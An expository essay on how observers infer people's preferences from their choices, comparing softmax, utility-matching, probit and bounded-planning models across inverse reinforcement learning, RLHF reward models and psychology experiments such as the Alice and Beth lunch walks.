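In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues introduced a maximum-entropy principle for the observer in inverse reinforcement learning. Many decision functions would earn a chooser the same average reward, and the principle is that the observer should choose the one with the most entropy, because any other would assume a regularity for which there is no evidence. If the observer knows only that a player averages 15.8 points when the options are worth 20, 10 and 10, the observer should choose softmax with β = 0.1. The principle is a reasonable default for an observer who knows nothing about how the chooser errs. An observer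 who knows that the chooser is impatient or has a false belief has evidence of a regularity and should use it.

The argument needs more support if it is meant to describe the chooser. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone should care how random their own choices are. One answer is that choosing less randomly takes effort. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) model a chooser who weighs the value of the outcomes against this effort, which they measure by entropy.

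Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, make the cost one of finding out. Their chooser does not know at first what each option is worth and can study the options before deciding, but studying is costly. She asks as many questions as it pays her to ask and then takes the option that looks best. If she pays a price λ for each unit by which she reduces her uncertainty, measured by entropy, her probabilities are

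P(option) = p(option) × exp(U(option)/λ) ÷ the sum of p × exp(U/λ) over all options

where p is how often she takes the option on average, across all the situations she thinks possible. If the options look alike beforehand, all the p's are equal and cancel, leaving softmax with β = 1/λ. This puts into a formula the idea that people concentrate harder when more is at stake.

Plain softmax is wrong when the options do not look alike beforehand. Suppose a diner expects one of two restaurants to be better and goes there four times in five on average. On a night when both are equally good, the formula still gives odds of 4 to 1 for her favourite, whereas plain softmax gives even odds. An observer who assumed plain softmax with β = 0.1 would conclude that she valued dinner there that night about 14 units more than dinner at the other restaurant.

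The argument also depends on how the cost of information is measured. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, prove that, for a given set of prior beliefs, other measures of cost can produce any model in which a chooser maximises utility plus random noise. So costly attention makes graded choice likely, but it implies softmax specifically only if the cost is measured using entropy.

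These accounts also differ on what would change β. If β reflects unseen influences, it should rise when the observer learns more about what matters to the chooser. If it reflects the effort of examining the options, it should rise when that effort falls, regardless of what the observer knows. An observer who estimates β in one setting and uses it in another is relying on one of these accounts.

### Comparing two answers: the Bradley–Terry model

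Developers who train language models on human comparisons use the softmax rule for two options. Statisticians call it the *Bradley–Terry model*, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. In RLHF, a program called a reward model gives each answer a number r, and the assumed probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

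P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is softmax with β = 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, usually by minimising the sum of −ln P over all comparisons, where P is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. If the model puts A ahead by 2 units, it gives A a probability of 0.88. A choice of A then adds 0.13 to the sum, while a choice of B adds 2.13. Training on a choice of B moves the two rewards closer together.

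The formula depends only on differences in reward. If each comparison is between answers to the same prompt, the developer could add 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt and fit the data equally well. The developer therefore cannot tell from the comparisons whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another.

The model also makes the testable prediction that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 9 to 1. When the comparisons come from many people, the reward model receives the same 3-to-1 split between A and B whether everyone prefers A but misjudges one comparison in four, or a quarter of them really prefer B.

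### Single actions and whole routes

Many choosers act in sequences, and an observer can apply softmax to each action or to the sequence as a whole. In the first version, the probability of an action depends on its value Q, the reward it brings now plus what the chooser can expect afterwards:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × Q(action))

In the second, the observer treats every complete *trajectory*, the full series of actions from start to finish, as one option:

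P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × total reward of the trajectory)

Suppose a commuter can take three routes to work, each worth 10 to her. One starts with a left turn at a junction, and the other two start with a right turn and split later. An observer who applies softmax to whole trajectories sees three equal options and expects her to turn left one time in three. If he instead applies it to single actions, as *Social cognition* does for agents crossing a grid, he values each turn by the best route it leads to. Both turns are then worth 10, so he expects her to turn left half the time.

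The answer changes again if the single-action observer assumes that unseen influences affect the commuter's choices. In the version that Rawat and Rust describe, the commuter knows that something will make one of the two right-hand roads more attractive on the day, and that she can pick that road when she reaches the second junction. With σ = 10, that junction is worth 10 + 10 × ln 2, or about 16.9, and she turns left one time in three, the same rate as in the whole-trajectory version. This version and the whole-trajectory version agree whenever the result of every action is certain and later rewards count in full.

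Softmax over single actions and softmax over trajectories can give different probabilities when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one action brings a certain reward of 10, and another an even chance of 20 or 0. Both have an expected utility of 10, so softmax over single actions gives each a probability of 0.5. A simple trajectory version weights each possible outcome by its chance and by exp(β × reward). With β = 0.1, the gamble gets a weight of 0.5 × 7.39 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.2 and the certain reward gets 2.7, so the gamble has a probability of 0.61. With β = 1, its probability is above 0.999. An observer using this version expects the commuter to gamble as if she could choose to win. If she declines, he may wrongly infer that she dislikes gambling. Softmax over single actions is therefore safer for uncertain environments.

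### Ten dollars or twenty

If a person's utility is proportional to money, utility-matching implies that she chooses $10 over $20 a third of the time. Jern and colleagues doubt that anyone chooses like this, or expects others to.

Matching does even worse if utility is not proportional to money, because economists usually assume that the second ten dollars adds less than the first. If utility is the square root of the amount, for example, the person takes $10 over $20 41 per cent of the time. Raising the utilities to a high power would make this mistake rarer, but her choices would no longer match the utilities. With utility proportional to money and a power of 7, she takes the $10 about once in 129 choices. The best defence of matching is that it applies only to repeated bets on uncertain events, the kind of case that suggested it.

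Softmax can handle the example if β is large enough. At β = 0.5 per dollar, the person takes the $10 less than 1 per cent of the time. But a β that suits banknotes may be far too high for sweets, where hidden considerations are more likely. Jern and colleagues leave open how people's expectations vary from one kind of choice to another, whereas an observer who uses a single β for all of a person's choices has to assume that these expectations don't vary.

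### Options that are all bad

Matching also fails when utilities are negative. Jern and colleagues tried a matching rule as one alternative to softmax for choices between electric shocks. If one shock has a utility of −1 and another −2, the shares are 1/3 and 2/3, so the chooser would take the worse shock more often. With one good and one bad option, the shares may not even be probabilities, since utilities of 2 and −1 give shares of 2 and −1.

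Adding a constant to make everything positive only moves the problem, because the answer depends on the constant. Adding 3 to −1 and −2 gives the milder shock a probability of 0.67, and adding 10 gives it 0.53. Jern and colleagues instead changed the formula for negative options:

P(option) = 1 − |U(option)| ÷ the sum of |U| over all options

where |U| is the size of the utility without its sign. (They set the probability to 1 when there is only one option.) For the two shocks this gives a sensible 2/3 and 1/3. With three shocks worth −1, −1 and −2, however, it gives 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, which add up to 2. With n options the total is always n − 1, so the printed rule is a proper decision function only for two.

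The slip doesn't affect inferences about the agent's utilities. The total depends only on the number of options, so it multiplies the likelihood of every candidate set of utilities by the same factor, which cancels in Bayes' rule. To predict choices, one can divide by n − 1 so that the probabilities sum to 1.

However, a deeper fault remains, because after the division no option can have a probability above 1/(n − 1). If three shocks are worth −1, −100 and −100, the chooser takes the mild one just under half the time and a terrible one the rest of the time. Softmax avoids this problem because it uses only the differences between utilities. In Jern and colleagues' experiment, it also agreed better with what people inferred from choices between shocks.

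### The red bus and the blue bus

The standard objection to softmax is that adding a duplicate of one option makes the agent less likely to choose the others. If a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, softmax gives each a probability of 1/2. If a blue bus is then added that is identical except for its colour, softmax gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3, so the probability of driving falls. Intuitively, it should stay at 1/2, and the two buses should split the other half.

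The problem comes from Luce's axiom, which keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1 whatever else is available. Utility-matching also satisfies the axiom, so it has the same problem. Maximising has it too if tied options share the probability equally.

The same error affects what an observer infers from choices. Jern and colleagues admit that an observer using their model would infer that a commuter who passed up two buses likes driving more than one who passed up a single bus. If a commuter drives half the time when both buses are running, softmax with β = 0.1 implies that she values driving 6.9 units more than the bus, although she may value them equally.

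Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the independence property "quite unrealistic" in many situations and proposed a different model. *Probit* still assumes a maximiser with unseen influences, but it draws those influences from a normal distribution and lets them be correlated across options. Whatever makes the red bus attractive on a wet morning makes the blue one equally attractive, so the car is still chosen half the time. Without the correlation, probit would also give three equally good options 1/3 each.

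Probit takes more computation than softmax because it has no simple formula for the choice probabilities. Jern and colleagues had to run a separate simulation for every candidate set of utilities, so they used only 200,000 candidates, compared with 20 million for softmax.

McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, kept the softmax formula and applied it to groups of similar alternatives, so that a commuter in effect chooses between car and bus before choosing a bus colour. Another remedy, for populations, is to mix softmax choosers with different utilities. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues point out in *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children* that such a mixture can reproduce the choices of almost any population of maximisers. If half the town strongly prefers driving and half strongly prefers the bus, hardly any drivers switch when a blue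 bus is added. But each individual in the mixture still obeys Luce's axiom, so the mixture does not help an observer watching only one person.

### Correcting for similarity

Duplicates are a serious problem in robotics, because a robot that watches a person move an arm or cross a room faces a continuous range of possible trajectories, most of them with many near-twins. Bobu and colleagues designed a rule for this case, which they call LESS. It divides each trajectory's softmax weight by its total similarity to all the available trajectories, itself included:

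P(trajectory) ∝ exp(reward of the trajectory) ÷ its summed similarity to all trajectories

Similarity is greatest for trajectories with the same features, such as distance from an obstacle, and falls towards zero as their features become more different. In the bus example, similarity is 1 for duplicates and 0 otherwise, so the rule divides the car's weight by 1 and each bus's weight by 2. This gives the car a probability of 1/2 and each bus a probability of 1/4.

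To compare the rules, Bobu and colleagues asked people online to pick a route around an obstacle on a grid. One group was shown a route on the left, an equally long one on the right, and a worse one included to catch inattentive participants; 47.5 per cent went left. A second group saw two extra routes on the right, with the same length and number of turns. Softmax predicted that only 23 per cent of this group would go left, while LESS predicted no change from 47.5. The actual figure was 41 per cent, which differs significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS one, though the group had only 37 people. The second group also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither rule predicted.

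The correction requires the observer to know which differences between options matter. Two buses are duplicates only for a commuter who doesn't care about colour, and whether she cares is part of what the observer is trying to infer. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that LESS depends on features chosen in advance. In one simulation they hid from the robot two features that affected similarity, and LESS still inferred the reward better than softmax. They warn that it may not do so if a hidden feature makes all the options look different to the person.

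They also had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. In one task, people had to keep the mug away from a laptop. A computer cannot consider every possible path for the arm, so the observer compares the demonstration with a random sample of paths. In the laptop task, with one person's demonstration and samples of up to 100 paths, inferences varied less between samples under LESS than under softmax. When Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 demonstrations, softmax was more consistent. They suggest that softmax learns most from demonstrations that resemble few other paths, and that a pool of 12 is likely to contain at least one of these, which then dominates the result in every sample. Since nobody knew the participants' true preferences, the experiment could not show which rule's inferences were more accurate.

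## The third position: mistakes have causes that the observer should model

An observer who assumes slips or softmax noise expects mistakes to be random, so that over a long record the chooser most often takes the option she values most. But some mistakes are systematic, as when a smoker who wants to quit gives in on 95 days out of 100. An observer using softmax with β = 0.1 would infer from her record that she values smoking over not smoking by ln(95/5) ÷ 0.1, or about 29 units. Another year of the same behaviour would make the observer more certain that she prefers smoking.

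In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman give the example of a smoker who regrets smoking. A program that used the noise model to help her would offer her cigarettes.

The alternative keeps Bayes' rule and puts more into the decision function: what the chooser believes, how she treats delay, or how far ahead she plans. The observer then infers these together with her utilities:

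P(values, beliefs, biases | choices) ∝ P(choices | values, beliefs, biases) × P(values, beliefs, biases)

### Hyperbolic discounting

Someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow may still prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. *Hyperbolic discounting* explains this by dividing the utility of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how impatient the person is. If k is 1 per day and utility is proportional to money, $110 tomorrow is worth 55 today, so she takes the $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, so she prefers to wait for the $110. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

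An impatient agent does not show this reversal if it discounts exponentially. Each day of delay then reduces a reward by the same proportion, so waiting from day 30 to day 31 matters as much, relative to the rewards, as waiting from today to tomorrow. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that only exponential discounting rules out such reversals. It gives the example of an agent who buys a gym membership in order to exercise but, once she has it, prefers to go home.

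How such a person plans depends on whether she foresees her change of mind. A *naive* chooser assumes that her future self will weigh rewards as she does today. A *sophisticated* chooser knows that her future self will be tempted. Evans and colleagues give both types the same formula for expected utility:

EU(action, d) = U(action) ÷ (1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(next action, d + 1)

Both types choose by the softmax rule and set d to 0 when they act, but they predict their next action differently. The naive chooser predicts it using a delay of d + 1, as if the temptation will still look distant when she reaches it. The sophisticated chooser predicts it using a delay of 0, the delay she will actually use.

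### Alice and Beth go to lunch

In the paper's main example, Alice walks across a small grid of streets to find lunch. She can eat at a vegetarian café or at either of two branches of a donut shop. She takes the shortest route to the café but goes into the second donut shop on the way. Neither preference alone explains this, because the first donut shop was closer if she wanted donuts, and she should have kept walking if she wanted the café.

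Some invented numbers show how naive planning can produce this route. Let donuts be worth 10 to Alice and the café 24, with k = 1 per step. For simplicity, all the utility arrives with the meal, and softmax noise is negligible. (In the paper each meal also has a delayed utility, which can represent a donut that is pleasant now and regretted afterwards.)

| Destination | Discounted value at the start | Discounted value one step from the second donut shop |
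|---|---|---|
| First donut shop | 10/6 = 1.67 (5 steps away) | already behind her |
| Second donut shop | 10/7 = 1.43 (6 steps) | 10/2 = 5 (1 step) |
| Café, short route | 24/10 = 2.4 (9 steps) | 24/5 = 4.8 (4 steps) |
| Café, long route | 24/12 = 2 (11 steps) | not on this route |

At the start, the café by the short route looks best to Alice, so she sets off for it. When she is one step from the second donut shop, a donut is worth 5 to her and the café 4.8, so she stops for a donut.

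Beth has the same utilities but is sophisticated. She foresees that the short route would end in the second donut shop, so that route is worth only 1.43 to her. The long route passes no donut shop once she has set off and is worth 2, more than the 1.67 she would get from the first donut shop. She therefore walks the extra two steps and eats at the café.

An observer can reason backwards from Alice's path to her values. With donuts at 10 and k at 1, a naive chooser follows that path only if the café is worth between about 16.7 and 25 to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone straight to the first donut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have resisted the second. So a lunch of donuts can be evidence that she values the café more than donuts. Evans and colleagues' program infers something similar from Alice's walk, although it also allows for her choices being very noisy.

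They then gave the program data on three lunches by the same person, who ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by Beth's long route. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. Without time inconsistency in its model, it inferred that she preferred donuts and could explain the detour only as noise. The 0.59 also depends on the prior, and rises if the prior makes high noise less likely.

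### False beliefs

Beth's detour may come from a false belief rather than temptation. In another version of the example, a noodle shop on her route is closed, and she may not know it. She could have set out for noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café.

To allow for this, the program represents the chooser's beliefs as probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule as she sees more of the town, and calculates expected utility from them. If noodles are worth 30 to her and she is 90 per cent sure that the shop is open, the trip has an expected utility of 27 before discounting, although the shop is closed and she will get nothing. An observer who thinks she held this belief should conclude that she likes noodles a lot. If she knew that the shop was closed, the observer can't learn from her route how much she likes them. The observer therefore has to infer beliefs and utilities together.

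### Do people read these walks the same way?

Evans and colleagues compared their program with human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's walk. They had already seen two walks suggesting that the walker preferred the café, and they knew that she had accurate information about the town. They rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's, ahead of wanting variety or simply liking donuts or long walks.

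The second experiment gave people no such background and asked them to write their own explanations, 31 for a walk like Alice's and 40 for one like Beth's. Temptation was now less popular. People more often suggested that the walker liked the second donut shop better than the first, or that she was wrong about which shops were open. The program also rated these explanations above temptation, and its three leading explanations for each walk matched people's.

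In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and judged which place the walker preferred. Of these, 54 per cent chose the café, close to the program's 0.59. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 points either way, though the usual formula gives about 14 points for 50 yes-or-no answers. With either margin, the result is compatible with an even split. It shows that many people look beyond which restaurant the walker chose most often, but it is weak evidence that they weigh the lunches as the program does.

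None of the three experiments could check whether the judges were right, because the walkers were invented. Evans and colleagues assume that people judge preferences well in familiar situations, and they list finding a different standard as a priority for later work.

### Planning on a limited budget

People can also fail because they don't think far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, study this with a maze in which a player wants one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens only one door. A player who wants the blue gem may use her key on the first door in her way and then find a second door that she can no longer open.

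Softmax over single actions handles this badly, because it values each action by what the player could achieve afterwards if she planned well. Using the key cannot lead to the blue gem, so a softmax observer sees little reason for someone who wants that gem to do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead model how the player arrives at a plan:

1. She draws a search budget at random, which limits how many positions she will examine. Medium budgets are the most likely.
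2. She searches ahead from her current position. Each position she might examine next has a score f, the cost of getting there plus a rough guess at the distance left to the goal. Its chance of being next is proportional to exp(−f/γ), where γ sets how random the search is.
3. When the budget runs out, she adopts the plan she has so far, even if it stops short of the goal, and carries it out.
4. When the plan ends, or something happens that it did not anticipate, she draws a new budget and searches again.

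The rough guess in step 2 can ignore locked doors, which is why the player wastes a key. The randomness is in her planning, and her actions then follow the plan. A softmax observer gives a fair probability to the player undoing her earlier steps at random, so in one maze it still favoured the yellow gem after she had turned back for a second key. An observer using the planning model took turning back as a sign of a new plan and switched to the blue gem.

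A pilot study with eight people compared the two observers with human judgments on ten routes, six of which were inefficient or failed. The correlation with the average human judgment was 0.89 for the planning model and 0.51 for softmax. On the route with the second key, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80.

The planning model's advantage was less clear when Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured accuracy on computer-generated routes. After three quarters of a maze route, the planning model ranked the correct gem first 74 per cent of the time. Softmax did so 80 per cent of the time, but only when it was given, unrealistically, the positions the player would visit. Without that help its calculation did not converge, and it did no better than guessing. The planning model gave the correct gem a higher average probability, 0.61 against 0.42 for the assisted softmax observer. The softmax observer used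 β = 1 throughout, and a higher β might have reduced that gap.

The inefficient routes in this test also came from the planning model itself, so the test should have favoured the method. On routes produced by five people, the method identified the correct goal 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in a word-building task, again measured three quarters of the way through.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

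Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extended the planning model to allow three kinds of mistake. A player may briefly confuse her goal with a similar one, for example by trying to spell "paer" when she means "pear". She may plan too few steps ahead. Or she may do something she did not intend, such as dropping a block. The model represents this third kind with a constant probability of a random action, much like the error parameter.

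Alanqary and colleagues showed people animations of players in the gem maze and in a game where the player stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. At several points the animation paused and participants picked the goal or goals they thought most likely. Participants earned more for giving higher probability to the true goal. The researchers analysed the answers of 18 people for the maze and 27 for the blocks. The full model's correlation with the average judgment was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in the block game, higher than for softmax or for any version of the model with one kind of mistake removed.

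Softmax did worst when a mistake sent the player in the wrong direction for some time. In one maze, the player wanted the red gem and wasted a key on the first of two doors. People recognised the goal as soon as she opened that door, although they could see she would never reach the gem. The softmax observer lowered the probability of the red gem and favoured the yellow one, the only gem she could still get without a key. When a player stacked the letters "paer", people inferred "pear", while softmax gave a higher probability to words such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to spell from there.

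The full model's extra detail helped little when mistakes were brief. In mazes where the player took only a few false steps, softmax matched people's judgments slightly better than the full model. Softmax also did well in the block game when players planned badly, probably because they had to undo only one or two moves.

People could infer what an agent wanted without working out exactly what its mistake was. When Alanqary and colleagues asked participants about the last two animations, 81 per cent noticed a mistake in the maze when there was one, and 70 per cent did in the block game. But in the block game they correctly identified unintended actions only 20 per cent of the time.

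### Measuring how much the chooser thinks

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) treats the chooser's search budget as something to infer. It describes an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. In another maze, the path to the orange star is harder to find, though not longer, and the agent goes to the blue star. Softmax cannot explain the change because its probabilities depend on each action's true value, not on how hard that value is to work out. An observer who infers a small budget can explain both choices with the same preference, and could help by pointing the agent towards the orange star.

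For a budget b, the probability of an action is

P(action) = the sum over b of P(b) × P(action | values, b)

The observer estimates the utilities and the distribution of budgets from the same record. Many search methods improve their answer step by step, which saves the observer the time of running a separate calculation for each budget. A search that runs for 20 steps also produces the answers for 1 to 19 steps, so one run with the largest budget covers all the smaller ones.

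In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) go further by letting the planning depth vary from moment to moment. For example, a pedestrian might look ten steps ahead on an empty street but only two when a car is close. Their program learns one reward function and a set of policies that plan to different depths, then learns how to mix those policies in each situation. They tested it on 52 people guiding a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway.

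The table shows how often each approach made the correct prediction on cases it had not been fitted to.

| Task | Limited planning | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with simulated agents (Jacob and colleagues) | 44% | 20% (softmax) |
| Naming colours, grouped by players' skill (Jacob and colleagues) | 84.0% | 83.9% (softmax) |
| Naming colours, grouped by difficulty (Jacob and colleagues) | 82.7% | 83.5% (softmax) |
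| Chess, grouped by players' rating (Jacob and colleagues) | 44.2% | 43.8% (search of fixed length) |
| Crossing a road (Kim and colleagues) | 64.7% | 54.9% (standard inverse reinforcement learning) |
| Overtaking on a highway (Kim and colleagues) | 71.8% | 62.9% (standard inverse reinforcement learning) |

The large gain in the first row comes from agents that Jacob and colleagues programmed to plan exactly as their model assumes. For real people, the budget hardly improved the model's predictions and in one case made them worse. The inferred budgets were still informative. In chess, they were larger for stronger players, for games against stronger opponents and for slower games, as expected if they measure how much players think.

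Kim and colleagues' gains are more impressive because they come from predicting human behaviour on new maps and traffic patterns. Their program inferred a reward function consistent with the one from the standard method, so most of the improvement seems to come from a better description of how people pursued much the same goals. They also found that measures of planning depth correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety in the road-crossing task and impulsivity in the driving task.

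*More Than Irrational* (2025) models agents whose beliefs become biased because their memory is limited. Earlier models of limited thinking had mostly left out this cause of false beliefs.

### Too many possible explanations

Critics can reply that an observer with a long enough list of biases could explain any behaviour. If Alice eats donuts, the observer could conclude that she likes them, that she gave in to temptation, or that she thought the café was closed. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result covers the extreme case, in which the observer allows every possible decision function.

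With a limited list, Bayes' rule provides some protection, because it gives less probability to an explanation that fits only under special conditions. In the lunch example, naive planning accounts for Alice's walk only if the café is worth between 16.7 and 25. If the observer initially considers every value from 0 to 50 equally likely, only one sixth of those values would lead a naive planner to take her route, and the probability of naive planning falls accordingly. Evans and colleagues explain their program's ratings in the second experiment the same way. They say temptation scored below false beliefs and below a liking for one donut shop because temptation fits the walks only within a narrow range of utilities.

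The observer can also limit how much the model's settings vary. In a workshop version of *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary and colleagues fitted the settings separately to each animation, as if people adjusted their assumptions to each player. The correlations with human judgments were 0.88 and 0.89, hardly better than the 0.87 and 0.86 they got with one group of settings for each game. The model therefore fits well without being adjusted to each animation, though in both versions they chose the settings that best matched the judgments.

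A stronger reply is that explanations which agree about one choice make different predictions about other choices. For example, if Alice has gone to the second donut shop, we can compare what three explanations of her choice predict in two new situations.

| Explanation of her first lunch | Someone tells her that the first donut shop is open | The café is closed, and she knows it |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers the second donut shop | second shop | second shop |
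| She did not know the first shop was open | first shop | second shop |
| She was heading for the café and gave in | second shop | first shop |

The two situations together separate all three explanations, though neither does alone. If Alice still goes to the second shop when she knows that the first is open, she was not misinformed. If she goes to the first shop when the café is closed, she has no special liking for the second, and temptation becomes the best explanation of her original lunch.

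How well an observer can model the causes of an agent's mistakes depends on the situations in which the agent can be observed. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) simulated players who pay to uncover rewards on a branching tree before choosing a path through it. The aim was to find which trees best reveal how many steps ahead a player plans and how much she can remember. Some trees exposed differences between players in these abilities, while others led to ambiguous behaviour, and no tree was best for every purpose.

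*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical bounds on how well past behaviour can predict an agent's behaviour in a new setting, even when a consistent picture of the world guides the agent. An experimenter can close the café and see where Alice goes, but a recommender system that has only her past lunches may never observe the situation that would show whether temptation or taste explains her choices.

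## What human observers assume about other people's choices

People interpret one another's choices without deciding which decision function to use. Psychologists have tried to find out which one people rely on, usually by showing them a record of choices, asking what the chooser knew or wanted, and comparing the answers with what Bayes' rule gives under each function.

### Judging players of the shape game

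Jern and Kemp ran two experiments with the shape game, in which a player earns points for picking a shape that differs from the shapes in two boxes. In the first, a card hid both boxes, only Box 1, or neither before the player chose, and participants had to work out what the player could see. In the second, described earlier, participants judged what the player valued. Fifteen students took part in the first experiment, and the same fifteen and two more in the second.

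The students first played six rounds with each card themselves. They then saw three ten-round records, one round at a time, and after each round rated from 1 to 7 how likely each card was. One record had ten full mismatches, another had six full mismatches and four matches with Box 1, and the third was the record analysed earlier, with its odd eighth round. Jern and Kemp rescaled each person's ratings to add up to 1, averaged them, and correlated the averages with the predictions of four models.

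| Model of the observer | What the player could see (15 people) | What the player valued (17 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes maximising | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Assumes utility-matching | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Only rules out cards that the record contradicts | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| General-purpose learning program without goals | 0.86 | 0 |

Utility matching does badly because it predicts low-scoring choices too often. In the first experiment, a player who sees only Box 2 expects 15 points from either shape that differs from it and 10 from the same shape, so a utility-matching player would choose the same shape a quarter of the time. After six full mismatches and four matches with Box 1, an observer who assumes utility matching is 46 per cent sure that the player saw both boxes and 41 per cent sure that the player saw only Box 2. An observer who assumes maximising is 98 per cent sure that the player saw only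 Box 2.

In the second experiment, ten full mismatches in a row give the matching observer no evidence about whether both boxes count or only Box 2 does, because a matching player makes a full mismatch half the time on either card. From the same choices, the maximising observer assigns a probability of over 99 per cent to both boxes counting.

The learning program assumes nothing about how people choose, yet its predictions correlate with people's ratings at 0.86 in the first experiment. It scores 0 in the second experiment, which is therefore better evidence that participants assumed something about choice.

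### How participants read the odd round

Participants' judgements did not always match the maximising model. After the odd eighth round of the third record, the model assigns a probability of 1 to the player being unable to see either box. In the first experiment, participants also rated the card for this possibility highest from round eight onwards, but they were less certain, and their average rating for it fell over the last two rounds.

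A small error parameter would produce this kind of fall. Rounds nine and ten were both full mismatches. A player who sees only Box 2 makes a full mismatch about half the time, and a player who sees neither box makes one a third of the time. If round eight might have been a slip, each of these rounds is therefore evidence for "Box 2 only". With ε = 0.02, the probability that the player saw neither box is 0.75 after round eight, 0.67 after round nine and 0.58 after round ten. With ε = 0.1, it is 0.42, 0.34 and 0.26, so "Box 2 only" is more probable after each round.

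Jern and Kemp did not fit an error parameter. If all participants had used the same one, it would have to be below about 0.03 for "neither box" still to be ahead after round ten. But Jern and Kemp attribute the fall to a subset of participants who thought the round might be a mistake. If seven in ten participants allowed for no error and the other three assumed ε = 0.1, the average would fall from 0.83 to 0.78, although nobody would hold a view near 0.8. The averages therefore show that some people allowed for mistakes, but not how often those people expected them.

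### Ranking choices of sweets and shocks

In the first experiment of their 2017 paper, Jern and colleagues gave 85 students 47 cards each, with every card showing a choice somebody had made. For 43 students the choices were between bags of sweets, and for the other 42 they were between sets of electric shocks. The chosen option always contained an item called X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X, or could tolerate it if it was a shock. With sweets, they ranked a single X chosen over a bag of four other sweets highest, and cards that showed only one option lowest.

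The model observer starts with the same prior for every item's utility, adds up the utilities in each bag, and applies Bayes' rule. It then orders the cards by the average utility they imply for X. Jern and colleagues tried three decision functions and compared the order each one produced with the students' average order. They left out five students with very unusual rankings.

| Decision function | Sweets | Shocks |
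|---|---|---|
| Softmax (logit) | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Probit | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Utility-matching (adapted for negative utilities in the shock group) | 0.96 | 0.71 |

The figures for sweets provide almost no evidence about which rule people assume, because a rank correlation depends only on order. Jern and colleagues illustrate their method with a simplified case in which a sweet is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. The table gives the average utility an observer would infer for X in that case. The softmax column is theirs, and the other two come from applying the same method to the other rules.

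| Observed choice | Maximising | Softmax, β = 1 | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bag with X over another bag with X | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| X and A together over B | 1.43 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| X over A | 1.64 | 1.51 | 1.48 |
| X over A and over B | 1.78 | 1.56 | 1.51 |

All three rules put the four choices in the same order, so a rank correlation would give them the same score. But given the last choice, the maximising observer raises the estimate for X more than three times as much as the matching observer does. Jern and colleagues confirm that maximising makes nearly the same predictions as softmax for the full set of cards.

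The rankings hardly constrain β either. Jern and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the utilities in the prior from 0.25 to 16, which has much the same effect as varying β, and the fit barely changed.

The shock rankings separate matching from the other two rules, but the students in that group disagreed about what they were judging. Suppose someone accepts four shocks, including X, when she could have had one different shock. Under softmax, this is stronger evidence than any other choice that she finds X tolerable, because almost nobody who found X intolerable would make it. But the choice gives no reason to think that X is milder than the other three shocks she accepted.

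A student who judges X on its own should therefore put this card at the top, while a student who compares X with the other shocks should put it in the lower half. The card's mean rank was 28.5 out of 47, with a standard deviation of 14. Ten students' rankings fitted the first interpretation better, and 13 fitted the second better. Six fitted neither well, and the remaining ten belonged to no sizeable group. Jern and colleagues calculated the 0.71 for matching using only the first interpretation, so part of the shortfall may not be due to the decision function.

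Some students may have relied on surface features of the cards rather than reasoning backwards from a decision function. For 21 of the 39 students whose shock rankings Jern and colleagues analysed, a single feature, such as the number of items passed up, predicted the ranking better than the softmax model did. This comparison favours the features, because the researchers picked the best one for each student but fitted no parameters in the softmax model. But when they fitted a combination of features to some of the cards and tested it on others, one version reached 0.88 for shocks, against 0.90 for softmax. For sweets the figures were 0.85 and 0.98, so surface features explain those rankings less well.

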